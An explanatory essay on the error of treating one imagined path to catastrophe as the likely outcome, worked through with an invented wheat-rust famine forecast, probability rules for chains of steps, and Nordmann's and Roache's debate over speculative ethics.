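# Single-path reasoning about future catastrophe: why a possible outcome should not be treated as the likely one

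## Possible, plausible and likely: what the error is

Single-path reasoning means tracing one way events could lead to an outcome and then judging that outcome likely, without weighing the other ways events could go. Forecasts of catastrophe are especially prone to this error because no one can count past cases of a disaster that has never happened. A forecaster has to reason towards it step by step, and a well-told sequence of steps is easy to mistake for evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have named parts of the error, but the literature has no agreed name for the whole, so "single-path reasoning" is only a description.

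Here is an invented forecast of the kind in question:

> A new strain of wheat rust, a fungus, could evolve to overcome the resistance of the world's main wheat varieties. Winds would carry its spores through the big exporting countries within two seasons. Governments there would stop selling grain abroad. Nuclear-armed states that depend on imports will then go to war over food, and civilisation will not survive the war.

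Each sentence, taken alone, describes something that might happen, but the verbs become more certain. The fungus "could" evolve. The winds "would" carry it, which is fair as long as the reader remembers that this depends on the fungus evolving. By the last sentence, the war "will" come. The forecaster has dropped the "if" without offering evidence that any of the steps is likely. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of speculation about nanotechnology, called this shift the "if and then" syndrome.

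### Four kinds of possibility

Part of the difficulty is that "possible" has several meanings, and a forecast can be possible in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences about what cannot be the case or cannot be done. Each is true on some reading, but no single reading makes them all true.

Logical possibility is the weakest kind of possibility. A claim is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, according to the standard definition in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This rules out a married bachelor but not the wheat war, even in a version where the spores travel faster than light.

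Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature, so it excludes that version. Technical possibility is narrower still and covers only what people can build. No law of nature forbids a trip from London to New York in under an hour, but nobody has built a plane that fast. Nordmann makes this distinction to criticize people who assume that engineers can build anything the laws of nature allow.

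Epistemic possibility is different because it depends on what somebody knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* calls a claim epistemically possible when a given body of information does not rule it out. For example, it is possible, given what a detective knows, that the butler committed the murder, until the detective learns that he was in the gazebo at the time. Only the detective's information has changed. Similarly, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible. Saying that something could happen "for all anyone knows" is therefore partly a statement about what people don't know.

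Forecasts of catastrophe are mostly about epistemic possibility, which can be a very weak standard. On a strict view, a claim is possible unless the available information entails that it is false. In the encyclopedia's example, a detective has the butler's fingerprints on the gun, evidence of powder burns on the butler's hands, witnesses who say the butler held the only key, and film of him committing the murder. This evidence does not strictly entail the butler's guilt, so on the strict view he might still be innocent. By the same standard, almost any claim about the world is possible for almost anyone, and a person sitting at a desk could truthfully say "I might be standing on the moon right now".

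Some philosophers avoid that result by counting a claim as possible only if its probability reaches some minimum. Others still count nearly everything as possible but look at what speakers convey. People rarely mention a possibility that holds of nearly everything, so a person who says that something "might" be the case suggests that there is a compelling reason to take it seriously. This second account helps explain why an audience can hear that stronger claim in an alarming forecast, even though the forecaster can retreat to the literal claim that the outcome is possible.

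"Nothing rules it out" may mean only that nobody has checked. The encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which the mate of a salvage ship miscalculates from an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A more careful reading would have shown that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking holds that the mate's statement was false, even though nobody at the time knew better. Checking the wheat forecast might take an afternoon with a plant pathologist.

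### Plausibility and probability

A future is plausible if it is coherent and consistent with what people know. The word implies no particular probability. A war over wheat and a decade of adequate harvests are both plausible in this sense.

Usage varies, though. A University of Turku page on futures research (2023) defines a plausible event more strictly, as one that follows from a credible set of generalisations and a credible description of the present. A possible event only has to be consistent with what is known. *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) observed that people who work on foresight often use the three words interchangeably. The weaker sense of "plausible" is safer here, because someone who has agreed that a story is credible is more likely to expect it.

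Probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes full belief, which a person either has or lacks, from partial belief, which comes in degrees and is usually measured by probability. Any number of incompatible futures can be plausible at once, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. In an example from the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, if the chance of a new pandemic within ten years is 20%, the chance of no new pandemic in that time is 80%. Raising the probability of the wheat war therefore means lowering the probability of other outcomes.

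A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, export bans may be rare in ordinary years but very common after a failed harvest. The forecaster could be right that governments would ban grain exports if the harvest failed, but that would not show how likely the harvest is to fail.

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. For the rust, the class might be earlier epidemics of crop disease, and the forecaster would count how many spread across several exporting countries and how many of those ended in export bans. Choosing the class takes judgement. A large class of all crop diseases includes many dissimilar cases, and it may give quite a different answer from a small class of closer ones, such as diseases of a staple crop that struck several exporters at once. There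 are no past cases of the last step, a nuclear war over food, so the forecaster can use a looser class, such as past crises between nuclear-armed states, or admit to guessing.

### Three moves that make up the error

The wheat forecast contains three mistakes: taking "not ruled out" to mean "likely", treating the best guess at each step as settled, and leaving alternative futures unexamined.

Ordinary speech makes it easy to mistake "not ruled out" for "likely". When Teigen and his colleagues studied how people explain why an activity is risky, the explanations always covered how bad the harm would be, but fewer than 10 to 15% mentioned its probability or frequency. People said "can" instead, for example that mountain climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed". Teigen (2025) points out in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career's work, that "can"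 fits every degree of risk. He once described to a class a lottery of 1,000 tickets, with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked the students to complete the sentence "it is possible to win ...". Most wrote $1,000, and they gave the same answer when he then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win.

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed participants distributions such as the life of laptop batteries, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. People used "can" for the extreme, writing that the batteries "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, reported the same tendency in climate forecasts. More worryingly, people in a further experiment in the 2013 paper took "can" statements to imply probable outcomes. A speaker who says that an extreme outcome "can" happen may therefore lead listeners to expect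 it.

**Treating the best guess at each step as settled.** Suppose a forecaster lists five ways governments might respond to a failed harvest and gives an export ban 30%, more than any of the others. The ban is the best guess, but it is still probably wrong. If the forecaster begins the next step with "once exports have stopped", they have ignored the 70% chance that governments respond in another way.

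People overrate the best guess, at least when the question is about a quantity. *What is a “likely” amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) notes that official scales for probability words suggest keeping "likely" for events above 60%. In one of the paper's tests, participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway, and 79% of them called a cost between $100 million and $110 million likely, although the probability of that range was 16%. Few called the costs at either end of the distribution likely, though these also covered 16%. Across the paper's six studies, with 2,228 lay participants, people also overestimated the chances of the central values, even with the correct figures in front of them. The middle of the range seems to feel likely because it is typical. The studies cover only single judgements, not what happens when people build a further step on one.

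This error may be hard to notice because it resembles a legitimate way of reasoning, the deductive proof. Each line of a proof is as secure as the premises behind it, and there is "no loss of confidence as derivations get longer", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A forecaster who treats a best guess as a premise is reasoning as if the forecast were a proof, and doubt about the early steps does not carry through to the conclusion as it should.

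A forecaster who follows a single path does not think of rival futures, and so never judges how likely they are. If a disease threatened the wheat harvest, for example, breeders might release a resistant variety, farmers might spray or plant maize, importers might ration bread and buy rice, and hungry governments might bargain with their neighbours, as governments often do.

The wording of a forecast may also contribute to the error. Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people to finish sentences that contained a probability phrase. "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ..." drew reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. "It is not quite certain" that they will go up drew reasons against one, such as new oil fields. Both phrases can describe the same uncertainty, but they prompted opposite reasons. This suggests that opening a forecast with "could" invites reasons why the event would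 happen, and after four steps there may be many such reasons and none against it. The evidence for this comes from sentence completions, which did not measure how professional forecasters think.

A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. Someone might estimate the probability of every step at 50%, never confuse "possible" with "likely", and still fail to consider what else could happen. This does not always exaggerate the danger, because some of the futures they overlooked may lead to the same disaster by another route.

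### A path is not an outcome

A path is one particular sequence of events, such as crop rust, failed harvests, export bans and war. An outcome is an end state, such as the collapse of civilisation, whether it comes about through this war, another war or a pandemic. A traveller leaving Paris for Rome has dozens of possible routes, so any exact sequence of roads and stops may be improbable even though arrival in Rome is close to certain.

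The word "scenario" can refer to a path or to an end state. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, used it for a hypothetical sequence of events leading from the present into the future. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts how two corporate planners of the 1970s, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, changed the definition to alternative future states, regardless of the steps leading to them. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, while Wack's team assigned none to its two futures for international oil. So two people can argue about how likely "the scenario" is when one means a chain of events and the other means an end state.

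The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". By that definition, someone who writes a scenario makes no claim about how probable it is.

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe, including the 2026 argument over AI and human extinction, comes from confusing one path to an outcome with the outcome itself. This confusion can favour either side. A critic who shows that the rust story is improbable has not shown that civilisation is safe, because other paths to collapse remain. Someone who calls the story "just one example" of how collapse might happen still needs a reason to think that many paths lead there before treating collapse as likely. A single path supports a high probability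 for the outcome only if that path is itself probable. Otherwise, the case has to rest on all the paths to that outcome together, weighed against those that lead elsewhere.

Showing that an outcome is unlikely is not enough to justify ignoring it, because risk depends on severity as well as probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing civilisation would justify spending a great deal on wheat breeding. The IPCC considers "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" in its assessments because their consequences would be so large. Nature Asia's *Extreme global climate outcomes possible under moderate warming* (2026), a press release from March, described a study which found that drought, fire weather and heavy rain at 2 °C of warming could exceed the average projections for 3 °C or 4 °C. The release urged governments to prepare for plausible worst cases, which can be sound advice even if the worst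 case is not the probable one.

Teigen cites research led by Marie Juanchich, which found that people tend to disregard an event described as "unlikely" and recommends the term "low probability" instead.

A critic can make the opposite error by splitting a real danger into many steps and giving each one too low a probability, which makes the danger look negligible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

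## What probability theory says about a chain of steps

The wheat forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy both go wrong over how the probabilities of separate steps combine. The rules for combining them are short, and a smaller version of the forecast is enough to show them. This one has three steps and ends in a world famine instead of the fall of civilisation:

- A: a new wheat rust ruins the harvest in the main exporting countries.
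- B: governments there stop selling grain abroad.
- C: grain stores in the importing countries run out before the next harvest.

Suppose each step has a probability of 60%. That is far too high for a real epidemic, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

### Multiplying along the path

The chain rule gives the probability that all three steps happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

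P(A) is the probability that the rust ruins the harvest. P(B given A), a conditional probability, is the share of failed-harvest futures in which governments stop exports. Among futures in which the harvest fails and exports stop, P(C given A and B) is the share in which the stores run out. East Tennessee State University's *The Definition of Conditional Probability* (2024) gives the rule for any number of steps, with each step conditional on all the steps before it.

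Out of 1,000 futures, the rust ruins the harvest in 600. Exports stop in 60% of those, which leaves 360, and the stores run out in 60% of those, which leaves 216. The path has a probability of 21.6%.

Because each step either happens or doesn't, there are eight possible paths. The table gives their probabilities under two assumptions about what happens if the harvest survives.

| Harvest ruined | Exports stop | Stores run out | Every step 60%, whatever came before | Later steps only 10% if the harvest survives |
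|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| yes | yes | no | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| yes | no | yes | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| yes | no | no | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| no | yes | yes | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| no | yes | no | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| no | no | yes | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| no | no | no | 6.4% | 32.4% |

If each of the three steps has a 60% chance of going as predicted, whatever came before, the forecaster's path is the most likely of the eight. It still has a 78.4% chance of being wrong, even though the forecaster made the best available guess at every step.

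Picking the more likely option at each step does not even guarantee picking the most likely path. Export bans and empty stores should be much rarer when the harvest is good, and the last column shows what happens if each then has only a 10% chance. The most likely path becomes the one on which nothing happens, at 32.4%, even though "yes" was still the best guess at each step of the forecast. This is because most of the futures with a good harvest follow that one path, while those with a ruined harvest divide fairly evenly among four.

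The more steps a path has, the more probable each step must be for the whole path to be more likely than not. If all steps are equally probable, each needs a probability of at least about 79% on a three-step path and about 93% on a ten-step path.

### Steps that depend on one another

A ruined harvest raises the price of bread, which puts governments under pressure to ban grain exports, and a ban drains the stores of countries that rely on imports. If each later step is therefore 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the path has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 48.6%, more than twice what it was. That makes it plausible, but still slightly more likely to fail than to come true.

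A critic can miss this by using the wrong probabilities. In an ordinary year, export bans and empty stores might each have a 10% chance. Multiplying 60% by 10% and 10% gives 0.6%, which is 81 times too low if the true conditional probabilities are both 90%. The chain rule requires the probability that governments ban exports after the harvest has failed, but the critic used the probability for an ordinary year. This is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can happen without any bias against the conclusion.

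Dependence can also make a path less likely. Importing countries that see the rust coming may fill their stores early, and exporters may agree to share what they have. If each later step has only a 30% chance once the trouble has started, the probability of the whole path falls to 5.4%. A forecaster who knows only that the steps are connected therefore cannot tell whether the connection makes the path more or less likely.

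The separate probabilities of the steps in a path are not enough to work out the probability of the whole path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) makes this point about any two claims. If two events each have an overall probability of 60%, the probability that both happen can be anything from 20% to 60%. With three such events, the probability that all happen can be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how often they occur together.

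The connections between steps matter less when an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. Define the doubt about a claim as 100% minus its probability. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. The encyclopedia credits the first proof to Suppes, in 1966. If three premises each have a probability of 95%, their doubts add up to 15%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 85%, however the premises depend on one another. A short chain of well-supported steps can therefore justify a confident forecast. With ten premises at 95%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%. With three premises at 60%, the doubts add up to 120%, so the rule guarantees no minimum above zero.

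### From the path to the outcome

Famine could also come without the rust, from a drought across several regions or a war that closes the ports. To find the probability of famine, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen, using the law of total probability. An online textbook's section on the *Law of Total Probability* compares this to measuring the forest in a country with three provinces. If the provinces contain 100, 50 and 150 square kilometres of forest, the country has 300. The method works as long as the provinces cover the whole country and don't overlap.

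With only two "provinces", the forecaster's path and everything else, the law is:

P(famine) = P(path) × P(famine given the path) + P(not the path) × P(famine given not the path)

Suppose each of the three steps has a 60% chance, so that the path has a probability of 21.6%, and famine is certain if all three happen. If famine has a 10% chance across all other futures, the total probability of famine is 21.6% plus a tenth of the remaining 78.4%, or 29.4%. If it has a 50% chance across those futures, the total is 60.8%.

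The path is equally likely in both cases, but famine is probable in only one of them. The path's 21.6% is only the minimum chance of famine. To determine whether famine is probable, the forecaster and any critic would have to study the 78.4% of futures that the story leaves out, and further research on wheat rust might be little help with those.

The difference also matters for prevention. In the 60.8% case, nearly two-thirds of the probability of famine comes from futures outside the rust path. If plant breeders eliminated the rust and the other futures kept their relative probabilities, the chance of famine would still be 50%. A government that considered only the rust path could spend its whole budget on resistant wheat and leave the country at serious risk of famine.

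### Arguments joined by "and" and by "or"

The rust path is a conjunctive argument, meaning that its conclusion needs every one of its steps to hold. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several conditions is enough, as when rust, drought or war could each cause a famine on its own. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, states that a disaster requiring several conditions together can be no more probable than the least likely of them. If any one condition is sufficient, the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition.

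Suppose there are three independent routes to famine, each with a 20% chance. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance of famine is 48.8%, even though each route is unlikely.

The entry's examples come from the debate about artificial intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith models a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true, while Nate Soares models the danger as several conditions, any one of which would cause catastrophe. Both forms are simplifications, according to the entry, since a real disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

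The same argument can look conjunctive or disjunctive depending on how someone writes it. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. She will go if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a new coffee machine, so the prediction seems to have several independent supports. But she also has to have money and want something, and the supermarket has to be open. If it is closed, she can't buy anything there, whatever her reasons for going.

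The post uses the example against the claim that many separate lines of argument support the danger from AI. It argues that they all assume an AI could improve itself explosively, so the danger can be no more probable than that assumption. This reasoning is sound if every line does depend on the assumption, which a defender could deny. The same reasoning applies to famine. If the rust, the drought and the war would each cause a famine only when rich countries refused to share their food, and that refusal has a 30% chance, then famine has at most a 30% chance. Adding more routes that depend on the same refusal would not raise that limit.

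A commenter on the post called the choice between the two forms a false dichotomy, because anyone can rewrite any such claim in either form. Famine happens if the rust *or* the drought *or* the war causes it, so the world escapes famine only if it avoids the rust famine *and* the drought famine *and* the war famine. A sceptic can list everything that has to go wrong for disaster to happen, and an alarmed forecaster can list everything that has to go right for the world to escape. If they use the same probabilities and the same connections between events, they must reach the same answer. If they don't reach the same answer, at least one of them has made a mistake, and writing the argument out both ways is an easy way to find it.

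Doubt about a step should count for less if another step could take its place. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusion requires one premise that is about 91% likely and either of two others that are each about 82% likely. Adding up the probabilities that each premise is false guarantees only that the conclusion is at least about 55% likely. A refined version of the rule halves the doubt about each interchangeable premise, which raises the guarantee to about 73%. In the famine story, a blockade might cut off supplies as effectively as an export ban, so a critic who argued only that governments would not ban exports would have reduced the danger less than it seemed.

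### How the list of futures is divided

The modal scenario is the most likely scenario on a list. If a list has one catastrophe at 30% and seven good futures at 10% each, the catastrophe is the modal scenario. It is three times as likely as any other item, but there is still a 70% chance that it won't happen.

The seven good futures might differ only in which crops farmers plant. Someone who doesn't care about that could combine them into a single entry, "no catastrophe", at 70%, and the modal scenario would then be a good one. Someone else could divide the catastrophe into three kinds at 10% each, and the list would then have ten equally likely items and no modal scenario. Neither change would alter anyone's opinion about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on representing belief explains that what counts as one possibility depends on which features of the world matter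 in the context. Whether a catastrophe is "the most likely future" can therefore depend on how somebody drew up the list.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, examine the same pattern in ordinary guessing. Latif has to choose between four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. A sensible person asked where Latif will go can guess Yale, but should say no if asked whether he will go to Yale, because there is a 62% chance that he will go elsewhere. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people balance accuracy against informativeness when they guess. "Not Yale" is more likely to be true than "Yale", but it is a strange answer to "where?" because it covers the three less likely schools and leaves out the most likely one.

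Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, thinks this is too lenient. People often answer a big question by asking smaller ones, as when a detective trying to identify the murderer asks whether it was the butler. If "not Yale" is the right guess for the small question, it is odd for "Yale" to remain the right guess for the big one. Teague thinks the two guesses contradict each other, and that a good theory of guessing should explain the conflict rather than take it for granted.

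They disagree about what makes a guess rational, but neither side disputes the percentages. A forecaster can therefore report the percentages along with the guess. "Yale, at 38%" gives both the best guess and its probability. Someone who heard only "Yale" while deciding whether to rent Latif a flat nearby could easily be misled.

### Why detail lowers a scenario's probability

Every detail added to a scenario rules out some futures that the shorter version allowed. Famine after a wheat rust cannot be more probable than famine, because every future that contains the first also contains the second. This is the conjunction rule. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. It holds whether or not the events are independent, and whatever probabilities anyone gives them. Tversky and Kahneman note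 that it also holds in several rival systems for measuring uncertainty, so a person who distrusts ordinary probabilities can't easily reject it.

In the running example, where famine has a 10% chance off the path, the probability of famine by any route is 29.4%, and the probability of famine by way of all three steps is 21.6%. If the forecaster adds that the rust will first appear in a particular country, which has a one-in-four chance, the latter figure drops to 5.4%. Adding a detail never raises the probability, and it lowers it unless the detail was certain to be true anyway. People often feel that added detail makes a story more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

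Learning that an event has happened can raise the probability of an outcome, but predicting the event does not, and the two are easily confused. On the assumptions above, news that the harvest had failed, exports had stopped and the stores were empty would raise the chance of famine from 29.4% to 100%. The 100% is the probability of famine given those events. A forecaster who tells the whole story in advance is claiming that those events and the famine will all happen, which has a probability of 21.6%. A detailed scenario can lead readers to imagine that the early steps have already happened, which makes the ending look certain.

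Detail is still useful because it can show how an outcome might come about and gives other people specific steps to check. A bare prediction of "famine" is more likely to be right than a detailed one, but people can't learn much from it.

### Futures that nobody has thought of

The law of total probability works only if the cases cover every possible outcome, and a list of named futures rarely does. The probabilities in the list with one catastrophe and seven good futures already add up to 100%, which leaves none for any future its author failed to imagine.

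Suppose the author keeps back 20% for futures nobody has thought of and scales the others down in proportion. The named catastrophe falls from 30% to 24%, and each good future from 10% to 8%. This corrects for overconfidence in the list, but it can raise or lower the total chance of catastrophe, because some of the unlisted futures may be catastrophes too. If catastrophes make up half of the 20%, the total is 24% plus 10%, or 34%, and if they make up none of it, the total is 24%.

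A tree of yes-or-no steps formally avoids this gap, because "governments do not stop exports" covers everything else governments might do, including things no one has considered. But unconsidered events still affect the chance of famine on the other seven paths. A forecaster who estimates that chance at 10% by thinking of a few droughts and a war may be leaving out most of the ways a famine could start, or most of the ways people could prevent one.

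### What the rules leave open

The 60% figure for each step has not yet been explained. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine how likely an event is and only constrains how probabilities relate to one another. Someone who gives each of the three steps 60%, treats them as independent and then calls the whole path likely has broken the rules. But a forecaster can follow the rules and get 86% for the path by giving each step 95%, or 1 in 8,000 by giving each step 5%.

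Modest disagreements about the steps can become large disagreements about the path. The three-step path has a probability of 12.5% at 50% a step and 34.3% at 70% a step. A forecaster unsure of the inputs can give a range instead of a single figure. For more complicated arguments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes methods, developed by Hailperin and Nilsson, that turn ranges for the premises into a range for the conclusion, though someone still has to choose the ranges for the premises.

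The LessWrong post gives an example of how badly that choice can go. If no one had studied the safety of particle accelerators, its author might have given a 20% chance to an accelerator destroying the universe, because of some convincing arguments from a blogger who had never studied the physics. The author considers that figure wrong by many orders of magnitude. A commenter defended it, saying 20% would be a good starting point if one in five such arguments identified a real problem. That defence depends on knowing how often equally convincing arguments have been right. Nobody can collect a fair sample of arguments that humanity is about to end, because people can only outlive the deadlines of those that were wrong.

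## The philosophical case against speculative futures, and the replies

Probability theory lets a forecaster assign almost any probability to a step. In 2007, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticized an error earlier in the reasoning, which is to discuss the consequences of a step that nobody has given a reason to believe in. He was writing about ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines, so his targets were often hopeful visions rather than catastrophes, but the inference he attacked is the same. The replies to him raise a question that calculating a path's probability does not answer: how unlikely can an outcome be and still be worth preparing for?

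### How the "if" drops out

The "if" in the wheat forecast disappeared over several sentences, but in the statements Nordmann collects it disappears within one. Each statement begins with a technology that might be developed and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

His harshest example concerns research on ageing. Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop the ageing process, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. Sceptics are accused of keeping an imaginary treatment from the dying, when they have only doubted that researchers will find one.

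Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. This claim is milder than the charge that opponents of the research are complicit in murder. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, who replied to Nordmann in 2008, pointed out that he does not attribute that charge to de Grey or anyone else, so it is best read as an illustration of where the reasoning can lead. A supporter of the research could also acknowledge that success is uncertain and argue that even a 1% chance of ending ageing justifies the cost. An opponent could then dispute the probability or the budget without being complicit in murder.

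Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes had learned to spell words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 they could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann observes that the minutes contain neither a claim that the trend will hold nor any questioning of it. He thinks readers take it for granted because they have in mind Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

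"A similar rate of progress" could mean that patients' speed rises by the same amount every four years or that it multiplies by the same factor, and two measurements are not enough to tell which. If patients gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach about 173 bits a minute by 2020, or 22 letters a minute. That is far slower than speech, which comes to 6,000 bits a minute at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word and eight bits to a letter. If their speed instead multiplied by 20 every four years, they would overtake speech around 2013 and reach about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020.

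Nordmann's own objection is more basic, because he denies that there was any trend to extend. Thoughts have meaning, and he saw no clear progress in several centuries of attempts to locate them in the brain. On this view, faster spelling was not an early stage of mind reading, and people who worried about the privacy of thoughts were extrapolating from a line of research that had not begun.

Nordmann does not object to climate forecasts, although they also start with "if". They don't assume any new technical powers or scientific breakthroughs. He imagines someone saying that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming continues. Listeners don't respond by writing an ethics for underwater life. They ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it, and they can investigate both questions now. But the same sentence would become an "if and then"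 if a Dutch minister evacuated Rotterdam because of it without first checking the warming trend.

### Nordmann's three arguments

Nordmann's first argument is that this kind of foresight rests on credulity, and so does not deserve to be taken seriously. He cites a 2006 *Guardian* article that predicted that in 30 years people with a life expectancy of 110 would routinely use brain implants. The article described this as the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Nordmann complains that the assessment did not draw on cognitive scientists or medical researchers. The prediction seemed moderate only because others were wilder.

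As part of this argument, he distinguishes physical from technical possibility, citing a remark by Alasdair Urquhart about thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Urquhart noted that a program that can pass for a human in conversation may exist as a mathematical object without being a device anyone could build. Modern chatbots have made that example look much less remote. The distinction is still sound, but the limits of engineering change, so a confident claim about what they are is also a forecast.

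*Against nanoethics*, a blog post by a member of a European working group on human enhancement, describes Nordmann presenting his case to the group. It also lists remedies he had proposed, including having historians and statisticians examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technology grows exponentially. Nordmann wanted scientists to say publicly what is technically feasible, because he thought it too much to ask citizens to prepare for everything the laws of nature permit.

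He also accuses some philosophers of reversing the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann says Bostrom is inferring equal probability from uncertainty. That seems unfair. Bostrom did call the two opposite assumptions equally unwarranted, but he concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it had an even chance.

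Nordmann's second argument would apply even to people who made no mistake about probability. He writes that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that people should not squander it on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes act on the brain, to treat tremors and severe depression. Nordmann thought ethicists should be looking at this treatment, which could alter mood at the flick of a switch.

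The third argument is that the questions are unintelligible. Nordmann holds that people cannot imagine being something other than what they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge whether a transformed humanity would be better. He asks whether the world would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. Because nobody can answer such questions about whole human beings, people consider separate functions instead and ask for more of each, such as a longer life or a higher jump.

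These arguments are compatible with thought experiments. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers have learned from the story without believing in the demon. Nordmann accepts that people can use immortality in the same way, to find out what they value, but he objects when they present it as foresight.

### Roache's reply

Roache replied to the argument from scarcity. She thought that Nordmann's other complaints did not together make a compelling case against speculation, and she doubted that the problem of unintelligibility existed. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction. In her view, ethicists should put their effort where it will do the most good, and sometimes that will be on a remote possibility. She argued that a rule against speculation would exclude some of the most important projects in ethics and leave scientists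 without guidance as their work progressed.

Roache made the central point in a comment on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. John Weckert and James Moor had defended a version that considers only credible threats. Roache noticed that this version is in one respect less cautious than cost–benefit analysis, which weighs each gain and loss by its probability, although supporters usually regard the principle as the more cautious approach. Under cost–benefit analysis, a severe enough outcome justifies preparation even when it is highly unlikely, whereas Weckert and Moor's version would exclude it if it were not credible.

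Her reply separates the judgement of how likely an outcome is from the judgement of whether to prepare for it, which an "if and then" statement combines. How likely the outcome is depends on evidence about the world. Whether to prepare also depends on how bad it would be, how much the preparation would help and what else people could do with the same effort. For example, people fasten their seat belts on journeys they expect to finish safely.

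A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a government can spend a sum of money on safer roads, which would save 500 lives over ten years, or on breeding wheat that resists rust. It estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that rust will cause a famine in that time, expects such a famine to kill 10 million people and thinks that the new wheat would halve the chance. The expected number of lives saved is the fall in probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake:

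(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × 10,000,000 = 5,000

By this measure, the wheat is ten times better than the roads. The government should still expect no famine, whichever programme it chooses. The wheat has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of making any difference, but it may be the right thing to buy.

With the other figures unchanged, the roads would be the better choice if the chance of famine were below 1 in 10,000, or if the new wheat removed less than a twentieth of the danger. Severity alone is therefore not enough for Roache's reply to succeed. Someone who wanted ethicists in 2007 to work on mind-reading machines would have to explain what those ethicists could achieve that later ones, with the machines in front of them, could not.

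### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The government might base its 1 in 1,000 estimate on records of past crop epidemics. The method is much less reliable when no comparable evidence supports the probability and the stakes have no upper limit.

Suppose a petitioner describes an obscure cosmic danger that would kill everyone alive and prevent the existence of all their descendants, whom the petitioner puts at 10 quadrillion people. The petitioner offers to reduce the danger by one chance in a trillion for the price of the wheat programme.

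| Programme | Fall in probability | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer roads | not a gamble | not a gamble | 500 |
| Resistant wheat | 1 in 2,000 | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Cosmic danger, first guess | 1 in a trillion | 10 quadrillion | 10,000 |
| Cosmic danger, second guess | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 10 |

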